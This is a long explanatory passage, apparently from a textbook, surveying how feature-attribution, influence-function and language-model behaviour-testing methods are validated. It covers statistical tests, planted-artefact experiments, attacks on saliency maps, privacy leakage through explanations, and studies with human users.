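Tests of whether a feature helps predict the true outcome are easier to check, because researchers can simulate both the features and the outcome. Tansey and colleagues ran the holdout randomization test on 100 simulated datasets, each with 500 observations and 500 correlated features. In an early version with only 4 relevant features, the test found nearly all of them and made almost no mistakes, so they raised the number to 40.

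The basic test fits a model to 80% of the data and uses only the other 100 observations for testing. A cross-validated version fits five models and tests each on the fifth of the data left out of its fitting, so every observation contributes to the test. Cross-validation raised power and made the results vary less from one dataset to the next. Tansey and colleagues have no proof that the cross-validated version is valid, but its p-values were valid or conservative in their simulations.

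They also measured how much weighting the redraws pessimistically reduces power. With a very pessimistic setting, the FDR fell to about 5%, half the target, but power was only 28%. Their automatic procedure usually chose a much milder setting, which reduced power only slightly.

The holdout test generally found more of the relevant features when the model predicted better. Its power was highest with the lasso, but even then it found only 45% of them. Knockoffs with a lasso found 15%. Knockoffs select features differently from the holdout test and compare coefficients rather than prediction errors, so this result alone does not show which difference matters.

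The test had low power with random forests in every trial. These models predict by checking whether features are above or below certain cut-offs, so a small change to a feature often leaves the prediction the same. The test counts such ties against the feature. The IRT treats ties the same way, so it would probably also miss important features when explaining a model built from decision trees.

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* introduces a method that does not need the features' distribution. It replaces a feature with a constant, such as zero after standardising the data, and measures how much a fitted model's prediction error rises. If the model ignores the feature, the difference in error on the same observations is exactly zero, and a threshold rule that compares positive differences with negative ones cannot use it.

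The method therefore splits the held-out data in half and measures the original error on one half and the error with the constant on the other. The difference for an irrelevant feature is then about equally likely to be positive or negative. If every feature used the same two halves, all the irrelevant features would have nearly the same difference and would pass or fail together, so the method makes a new random split for each feature. The method needs only a few model fits, whereas removing each feature in turn and refitting would take more than 500 fits for Tansey's data. The paper reports competitive FDR control, power and speed in simulations and on real data.

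The proof for this approach assumes that the fitted model approaches the best possible predictor as the dataset grows. If the model instead relies on an irrelevant feature because it is correlated with a relevant one, setting the irrelevant feature to a constant can raise the error and produce a false finding. The holdout randomization test avoids this problem but instead requires substitute values from the right distribution.

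### When the model's answers vary

Language models usually choose their words at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If the answer changes after someone edits the prompt, the edit may not be the cause. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this problem with distribution-based perturbation analysis. The method needs only the model's outputs and has four steps.

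1. Collect $k$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_k$ to the original prompt and $k$ answers $y'_1,\dots,y'_k$ to the altered one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity $s$ of pairs of answers. This gives two collections, one for pairs within the original answers and one for pairs across the two prompts:

$$P_0=\{s(y_i,y_j): i<j\},\qquad P_1=\{s(y_i,y'_j)\}$$

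3. Measure the difference between the two collections. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. The result is the effect size $\omega$.
4. Mix all $2k$ answers, divide them at random into two groups of $k$, and recompute the effect size. Repeat this $B$ times. The p-value is 1 plus the number of random divisions with an effect size of at least $\omega$, divided by $B+1$.

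With 20 answers to each prompt, for example, the test compares the similarities of 190 pairs of answers to the original prompt with those of 400 pairs that take one answer from each prompt. If the edit makes no difference, the labels "original" and "altered" are arbitrary, so the real split should look like a random one. The test shuffles answers the model has already produced, so the model doesn't have to generate more.

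The test shuffles answers rather than similarities. Each answer appears in many pairs, so the similarities depend on one another, and shuffling them does not guarantee a valid p-value. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) presents the first version of the method, which shuffled the similarities, so its p-values are less trustworthy.

### Results for role-playing prompts

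In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected the answers to stay much the same for four medical roles and to change for a comedian, a robot from the future, a reviewer for an AI conference and a child. The table shows how many roles had a p-value below 0.05.

| Model | Medical roles | Other roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
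| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Six other small models combined | 7 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust because some of their answers changed for the nurse or doctor role. Llama-3.1-8B does not fit that conclusion, and two of the other small models had no significant result for any role. A non-significant result also does not show that a model is robust, because the test may be unable to detect a further change if the model's answers already vary a lot. The counts are also not corrected for the eight tests run on each model. After the Bonferroni correction that Rauba and colleagues recommend for testing several edits, only the comedian role would be certain to remain significant for GPT-4.

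The effect size is hard to interpret on its own. With GPT-4, it was 0.20 to 0.25 for the medical roles, where the test found no change, and 0.32 for the comedian. Random variation therefore seems to produce values around 0.2, so a user has to compare each effect size with those from the shuffled answers.

Changing the embedding or the measure of difference changed the conclusions about significance:

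| Choice | Medical roles | Other roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ada embedding | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Jasper, Stella or Kalm embedding | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Euclidean or Wasserstein distance | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Energy distance, three versions | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The results with the Ada embedding match those reported for GPT-3.5, so the finding that medical roles leave the model's answers unchanged depends on the embedding. Rauba and colleagues stress that the pattern of effect sizes is more stable across embeddings. The child and comedian roles had the largest effects under each of the three other embeddings, and the medical roles mostly had small ones.

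The deeper problem may be the null hypothesis, which is that the two prompts produce exactly the same distribution of answers. Almost any edit to a prompt changes a language model's word probabilities slightly, so this hypothesis is nearly always false, just as conditional independence is nearly always false for a neural network's output. A significant result then mainly shows that the sample was large enough and the measure sensitive enough to detect the change.

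The test can also miss obvious differences. Rauba and colleagues used it to compare other models' answers with GPT-4's and found significant differences only for Llama-3.1-8B and the very small SmolLM. In the 2024 version of this comparison, the p-value was 0.10 for GPT-2 and 0.37 for MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image-generator prompts, although a person would be unlikely to confuse either with GPT-4. Prompt length also affected the results of a separate experiment, in which none of the eight roles had a significant effect once the prompt reached 800 tokens.

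An experiment on heart-disease advice comes closer to having a known answer. Rauba and colleagues made some edits that should not change the recommendation, such as giving the patient a new name, and others that should, such as changing the patient's cholesterol level or diabetes status. They measured how often the test detected a change after each kind of edit. Phi-3 did best when at most 1% of the irrelevant edits were allowed to trigger a detection, and Mistral-7B did best when the limit was 5%. These rates depend on both the model and the test, so a poor result could come from either.

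### Searching for patterns in a model's behaviour

Researchers can have a language model agent search for patterns in another model's behaviour, instead of testing a change that a person has chosen. The agent might generate the hypothesis that the model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English, then query the model to check. Testing many such hypotheses makes false findings more likely, as testing many features does.

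In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran searches on two text tasks and three image tasks, using Gemini, GPT and Claude models as the searching agents. They checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the resulting p-values. Searches without a statistical test had average FDRs between about 0.4 and 0.95.

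One remedy is to set aside half of the queries for a significance test of each proposed pattern. The test turns each p-value into an e-value, the payout of a bet against the null hypothesis, using $E=\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$ with a fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. The eBH rule, the e-value counterpart of Benjamini–Hochberg, then determines which patterns to report. As in the tests for concepts, with $K$ hypotheses and a target of $\alpha$, it reports the patterns with the $k$ largest e-values if all of those e-values are at least $K/(k\alpha)$.

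The drawback is that the user has to fix $K$ before the search. If a user allows for 40 hypotheses at a 10% target, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 400. If the agent then tests only 15, setting $K$ to 15 would have lowered that threshold to 150.

Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. This would normally break the guarantee, because an agent that sees its results can use them to decide how many hypotheses to test. In its basic form, DISCO therefore shows the agent only the broad range that each e-value falls in, not the model's answers. In the experiments, the agent also had to stop querying a hypothesis after three rounds, or earlier if the e-value reached 50. E-values from separate rounds multiply, so three rounds with a p-value of 0.01 each would give 125. The guarantee can still fail, with a probability that averaged about 3%.

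The table shows averages per search. "Confirmed" patterns had a p-value of at most 0.05 in the new queries. The FDR is a separate estimate based on all the new p-values, so it may not match the confirmed share. The last four rows used a 10% target.

| Method | Text: reported | Text: confirmed | Text: FDR | Images: reported | Images: confirmed | Images: FDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
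| Asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 0.67 |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 | 8.1 | 3.5 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model, then eBH | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.19 |
| Investigator agent, then eBH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive search with eBH, $K$ fixed | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.00 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0.01 |

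Adding eBH to the untested searches cut the FDR sharply but lost 36% of the confirmed patterns on average. DISCO confirmed more patterns than any other method in the table while keeping its FDR far below the target.

The FDR guarantee did not always hold in practice. One image task was to find out when a model draws too many right-handed people. When the agent simply asked the model and then applied eBH, the estimated FDR was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.42. Madras and colleagues suggest that some hypotheses were not valid or testable as worded, and eBH cannot correct for a hypothesis whose meaning changes between tests.

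Another rule tested accepts any pattern whose e-value is at least 10, without correcting for the number of hypotheses. Its FDR exceeded the target in a simulated search where true patterns were rare, but averaged only about 0.01 in the searches with language models, probably because the agents proposed many real patterns. Correction therefore matters more when fewer of the hypotheses are true.

These FDR figures are estimates from repeated queries, because nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours. The new queries used the same kind of prompt as the original ones, so a confirmed pattern might disappear if someone asked for the recipe in different words.

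## Comparisons on the same task, with planted causes and with human users

Because researchers cannot list everything a real model relies on, they can test an explanation method by planting a cause in the training data and checking whether the method finds it. Koh and Liang did this by deleting most of the children from the hospital data. Influence functions ranked the four remaining children highest, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. By contrast, 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the "under ten" feature.

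Koh and Liang compared influence functions with the model's weights, which is a different test from comparing them with LIME or SHAP. A weight describes the model as a whole, whereas a SHAP score also depends on how far the patient's value is from the average. Very few training patients were under ten, so for a child this feature is almost as far from its average as a yes-or-no feature can be. Some features with larger weights probably had ordinary values for the same child and would have scored lower. SHAP might therefore have flagged "under ten" too, though Koh and Liang did not try it. However, SHAP would not have shown that the weight depended on only four records.

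### Wrong labels in an email filter

For their second planted fault, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts spam from the words in an email, then simulated a person who checks emails in a chosen order and corrects each wrong label.

To choose the order, they estimated how much the loss on each email would rise if that email were left out of training. For a logistic regression this is proportional to

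$$\sigma(-y\,\hat\theta^\top x)^2\;x^\top H^{-1}x$$

The first factor is the squared probability the model assigns to the label opposite the recorded one. The second is large when few other emails contain similar words.

The second factor makes this order differ from sorting by loss. In an invented example, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for a mislabelled email full of common words, and 0.5 for one full of rare words. The losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so sorting by loss puts the common-word email first. If the second factor is 10 for the common words and 100 for the rare ones, the influence scores are 8.1 and 25, and the order is reversed. The model had partly adapted to the rare-word email's wrong label because few other emails provided evidence against it, which lowered that email's loss.

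Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking emails in order of influence found wrong labels faster than sorting by loss or checking at random. This is good evidence for using influence functions to clean data, at least with a logistic regression. It is weaker evidence for using them to explain predictions, because the calculation involves no test example. Random flips are also isolated mistakes. If someone had mislabelled every newsletter from one company, those emails would reinforce one another's wrong labels, and each would have less influence on its own loss.

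### Artefacts planted in photographs

Planting a cause in the inputs is harder, because a model may not use it. A network trained on X-rays with a watermark on every cancer case could use the watermark, the tumour or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) solve this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by first making the original labels useless. Ribeiro, who co-created LIME, is one of the four authors.

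Researchers took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned every photograph a new label at random, so nothing about the birds could predict the label. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue. A model that predicts the new labels accurately must be using the alteration. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on new photographs.

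For these 70 networks, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of the total score each method assigned to the altered region, ignoring the signs of the scores. The share should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods, which included LIME, SHAP and plain gradients, consistently came near that. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that random scores would give.

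Whether 69% is a failure depends on how people use the map. It means that an average pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much credit as one outside, which might be enough for a person to notice the region. But results varied with the type of artefact, so someone looking for an unknown artefact cannot know whether SHAP will detect it well. Making the artefacts more visible consistently helped only for SHAP with watermarks.

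The methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence. A network can use the absence of a watermark to make a negative prediction, so Zhou and colleagues count the place where the watermark would have been as part of the correct answer. LIME greys out patches of the image, which can hide a watermark but rarely creates one. A doctor who asks why a scan was classified as healthy may therefore get a worse explanation than one who asks why a scan was classified as cancerous.

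Real models usually combine artefacts with genuine signals, so Zhou and colleagues also kept some of the original labels. If a photograph keeps its label 80% of the time, the bird alone allows at most 80% accuracy, while the artefact allows 100%. Guessing gives 50%. Splitting the accuracy above guessing with the Shapley formula gives the altered region at least

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,[(1-0.5)+(1-0.8)]}{1-0.5}=70\%$$

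When the original labels became more informative, SHAP's share fell as expected for watermarks but not for the other artefacts. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the 70% comes from dividing accuracy across a whole test set, while SHAP divides single predictions.

A text version of the experiment tested attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of a sentence. People often read these weights as explanations. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network could only reach its accuracy of over 97% by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

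Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a similar model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights that feature. This seems sensible for any method in this field, and it requires one extra training run.

### Two impalas

In a photograph of two impalas, LIME selected only the animal on the left, and the One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) selected only the one on the right. Burns and colleagues filled in each animal with plausible background and ran the classifier again:

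| Image | Probability of "impala" |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 0.904 |
| Left impala replaced | 0.898 |
| Right impala replaced | 0.307 |

Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME identified a feature the model doesn't use, but their test doesn't quite establish that. They replaced the left impala only while the right one was still visible, and a model that needs just one impala would barely react. The left impala may be part of the reason the probability was still 0.307 after the right one disappeared.

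But this possibility does not justify LIME's answer. The left impala would get the most credit if replacing both animals lowered the probability to zero. Even then, the Shapley formula would give the left impala 0.16 and the right one 0.75, so a method that credits both should still rank the right one first. LIME may have chosen differently because it uses grey patches instead of realistic background, or because of noise in its random samples.

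The check also measures almost the same thing as the OSFT, so it was likely to favour that method. Burns and colleagues chose this photograph as an illustration, so it shows that the two methods can disagree completely and that LIME can miss a region with a large effect, but not how often either happens. It also clearly shows the value of looking at the altered image, because both animals are impalas and a person judging by eye could have accepted either explanation.

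### Word scores and training examples on two language tasks

Comparing input attribution with influence functions is awkward because the first scores words and the second scores training examples. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, looked for indirect signs of agreement. They fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

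They first checked the influence scores by removing 1,000 training examples at a time and retraining, with five random seeds. Removing the examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence by 6.0% for reviews and 11.6% for inference. Removing random examples lowered it by 1.7% for reviews and hardly changed it for inference. So the method found large groups of examples that mattered, but this test does not validate the handful a user would see.

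They scored each word with a saliency map, which multiplies the gradient of the loss by the word's embedding. A positive score means the word supports the prediction. They deleted one word from a test input, recalculated the influence scores, and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten.

| Deleted word | Reviews | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
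| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected the largest change after deleting the most positive word, because that removes the strongest support for the prediction. This happened with reviews, but with inference, deleting the most negative word changed the list more. A second test checked whether influential training examples tended to contain the highest-scoring word. It also showed agreement for reviews and the opposite for inference. Han and colleagues conclude that the two methods are consistent for reviews but not for inference.

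The saliency map and the influence scores still partly agree in the inference results. Deleting a word with a strong saliency score in either direction changed the list far more than deleting a word with a middling one, so the saliency map identified words that affected the influence scores. They disagree about which direction matters more. The inference results come from only 30 test pairs, and the comparison used gradients rather than LIME or SHAP, which might have behaved differently.

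Han and colleagues argue that single words are the wrong unit for explaining inference, because the answer depends on how two sentences relate. In one test pair, the model correctly decided that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The most influential training pairs were about unrelated subjects, but the two sentences in each pair shared many words. This suggests that the model relied on word overlap instead of understanding the passive voice, a shortcut that a heatmap over words could hardly show.

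To test the idea more broadly, Han and colleagues measured how strongly influence depended on word overlap. The dependence was about five times weaker for 50 ordinary sentence pairs than for pairs designed to expose this shortcut. When they added "not" to the second sentence of the designed pairs, this dependence dropped sharply, and training examples with negation became more influential. They caution that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

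### Is a similarity search good enough?

Computing the influence of 10,000 examples on one prediction took Han and colleagues about ten minutes on a graphics processor. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a method that needs much less computation would be good enough. It returns the training examples closest to the test input, comparing the vectors that the fine-tuned BERT computes for each just before its last layer. The method needs the model's internal activations and the training data, but no gradients.

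They used the same two tasks. For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the original prediction. They computed the influence functions for the last layer only.

| Method | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
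| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Nearest by distance | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| Nearest by angle | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Normalised influence function | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient similarity | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |

No method was best in every test. With 500 examples removed, similarity search was about as good as the gradient methods on reviews and worse on inference. With 50 removed, it was better than the gradient methods on inference, where the plain influence function was no better than chance. Results for random removal had a standard deviation of around 0.02, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. Fifty examples is closer to the number a user would look at, and at that size the evidence for influence functions is weak.

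Methods with similar results can still select different examples. Similarity search and gradient methods had only a modest rank correlation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influence functions and gradient similarity ranked examples in nearly the same order, and suggested that the Hessian may be unnecessary. Schoenegger and Roth later found a negligible average correlation between the same two methods. The high agreement that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found may partly come from the solver. They scaled the loss down heavily to help LiSSA converge, and if the series stops before converging, the result stays close to the plain gradient.

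They also repeated the word-overlap test on pairs that the model had wrongly accepted because the sentences shared words. The average overlap was 0.40 in random training pairs. In the ten most influential pairs, it was 0.44 for the plain influence function, 0.56 for the normalised version and up to 0.57 for similarity search. The plain version barely detected this shortcut, although Han and colleagues had found it useful for that purpose. The difference may be because Han and colleagues calculated influence for the last four transformer layers and counted harmful examples as well as helpful ones.

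Similarity search is simpler and much faster than influence functions. It took about 0.2 seconds for all 1,821 reviews in the test set, while influence functions for the top five layers took about five minutes per prediction, or about six days in total. Restricting influence functions to the last layer cut this to less than a hundredth of a second per prediction, so the practical choice is often between similarity search and an influence function that treats most of the network as fixed.

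### Influential words inside influential examples

A user given a list of training examples still has to work out what they have in common. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, propose highlighting the words that make a training example influential. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to the training example's features, as Koh and Liang did for the hospital records. Others combine a similarity search with ordinary word scores. The method can reveal a pattern that the test input doesn't contain, which input attribution cannot do.

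They tested it on film reviews that mention a numerical rating, such as "6/10". A model meant to classify reviews by their text can use the rating as a shortcut. To confirm that the model did this, they changed the ratings in 100 test reviews. Deleting the rating reversed 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with the most misleading value (1 for positive reviews and 10 for negative ones) reversed 38%.

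Each method then produced five words per review, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted how often they included a number from 1 to 10. Integrated gradients is the path-based method that shares SHAP's completeness and linearity. The last combination trains a small classifier to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential by their words.

| Where the method looks | Word scores from | Reviews with a rating in the top five |
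| --- | --- | --- |
| Test review | Gradients | 64% |
| Test review | Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Nearest training reviews | Gradients | 84% |
| Nearest training reviews | Integrated gradients | 53% |
| Nearest training reviews | Small classifier | 99% |
| Influential training reviews | Gradients | 98% |
| Influential training reviews | Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Influential training reviews | Small classifier | 48% |

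The best combinations found the ratings almost every time, but the choice of combination mattered more than whether to combine. Similarity search worked best with the small classifier, while normalised influence scores worked worst with it. Someone looking for an unknown artefact cannot know in advance which pairing will work. Influence scores without word scores found no ratings, but that test had little chance of succeeding because it treated every word in an influential review as equally important.

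A rate of 99% may also be too high. Even the most misleading rating left 62% of predictions unchanged, so the rating was probably not decisive for many reviews. Changing it often lowered the model's confidence, however, which partly justifies the method's high rate. The scoring treats a rating as belonging on every list, so a method that always returned one would score well.

The procedure that Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend deals with this in its last step, where the user changes a suspicious word or pattern in new inputs and watches the predictions. The hardest step is the first, because the user needs inputs on which the shortcut affects the predictions. Every review in this test contained a rating, but someone facing an unknown artefact would not know to collect such reviews.

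### Explanations that change when the prediction does not

If a small change to an image moves the explanation but leaves the prediction the same, a doctor might examine the wrong part of a scan. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for such changes by repeatedly adjusting a photograph's pixels in the direction that would most alter the saliency map. They kept the changes too small for people to see and chose the most successful version to which the model still gave its original label. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the centre of the map as far as possible, and a third shifted the scores towards a chosen area.

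They applied the attacks to plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes scores backwards through the network. On 512 ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10, all three could give very different maps for images that look identical.

A model that outputs the larger of two numbers shows why. For the input (0.51, 0.50), the output follows the first number, so the gradient gives it all the importance. For (0.50, 0.51), the output is still 0.51, but the gradient gives all the importance to the second number. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero switches in the same way. Shapley values with that baseline change only from 0.26 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.26. Ghorbani and colleagues did not test their attacks on LIME or SHAP, and this small example suggests that their results may not transfer directly to those methods.

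Influence functions can be attacked in the same way, and a single step is enough. The factor $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ in the influence formula does not depend on the test image, so an attacker can calculate it once, then find the pixel changes that reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this attack on a network that classifies images as roses or sunflowers, with only its last layer trained, on 1,000 images. They report that influence functions were similarly vulnerable.

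An explanation can change in this way without being wrong. In the two-number model, the gradient is right both times, because the output depends on a different number each time. The model itself is unstable, and a method that hid this would describe the model's behavior at that point less accurately. Users are wrong, however, to assume that an explanation for one image holds for a nearly identical one. The attacks also require a deliberate search with access to the model's gradients. Ordinary noise is less targeted, although shifting image boxes by a single pixel changed about one in seven of the OSFT's selections.

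### Showing training records to strangers

If the hospital used influence functions to explain predictions, anyone who asked about a misclassified child would receive the records of four other children, including their test results and lengths of stay. Removing the names might not protect these children, because few children under ten are treated for diabetes at any one hospital.

Requesting enough explanations could also reveal much of a training set. Outliers tend to be influential, so the most unusual patients, who are also the easiest to recognise, are the most likely to appear in the explanations.

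The explanations can even reveal that a particular person was in the training data. Suppose someone submits a patient's record to a service that uses normalised influence scores. If the training set contains that record with the outcome the model predicts, the record's score is the cosine of the angle between a vector and itself, which is 1, the highest possible. The service would therefore list that record first.

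LIME and SHAP avoid the direct form of this problem because they return scores for the user's own input. A hospital could also restrict influence functions to staff who may already see the records, or report only what the influential patients have in common. The word lists of Pezeshkpour and colleagues are one such summary. But a summary still reveals something about the patients when it describes very few of them, as in "the prediction depends on four patients under ten".

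### Studies with people

None of the comparisons so far measured whether an explanation helped anyone. Han and colleagues left open how users interpret influential examples and whether seeing them builds trust. Controlled studies of influence functions themselves are scarce, and most of the evidence for showing people training examples comes from experiments with no human participants.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a small study in which language processing researchers used different explanations to look for artefacts in training data. Word scores and training examples together helped them more than either alone. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the participants were specialists debugging a dataset, not patients or doctors trying to understand one decision. The training examples were also chosen with a normalised influence score and a similarity search rather than the standard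 influence function.

In an older study of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues planted a fault in a classifier by training it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted the model and how they thought it worked. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions.

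| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no comparison group, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look at the same photographs. The students had all taken a course in machine learning, so they knew that a model can learn the background. Showing them the 20 training photographs might have revealed the snow just as quickly, but the study did not test this.
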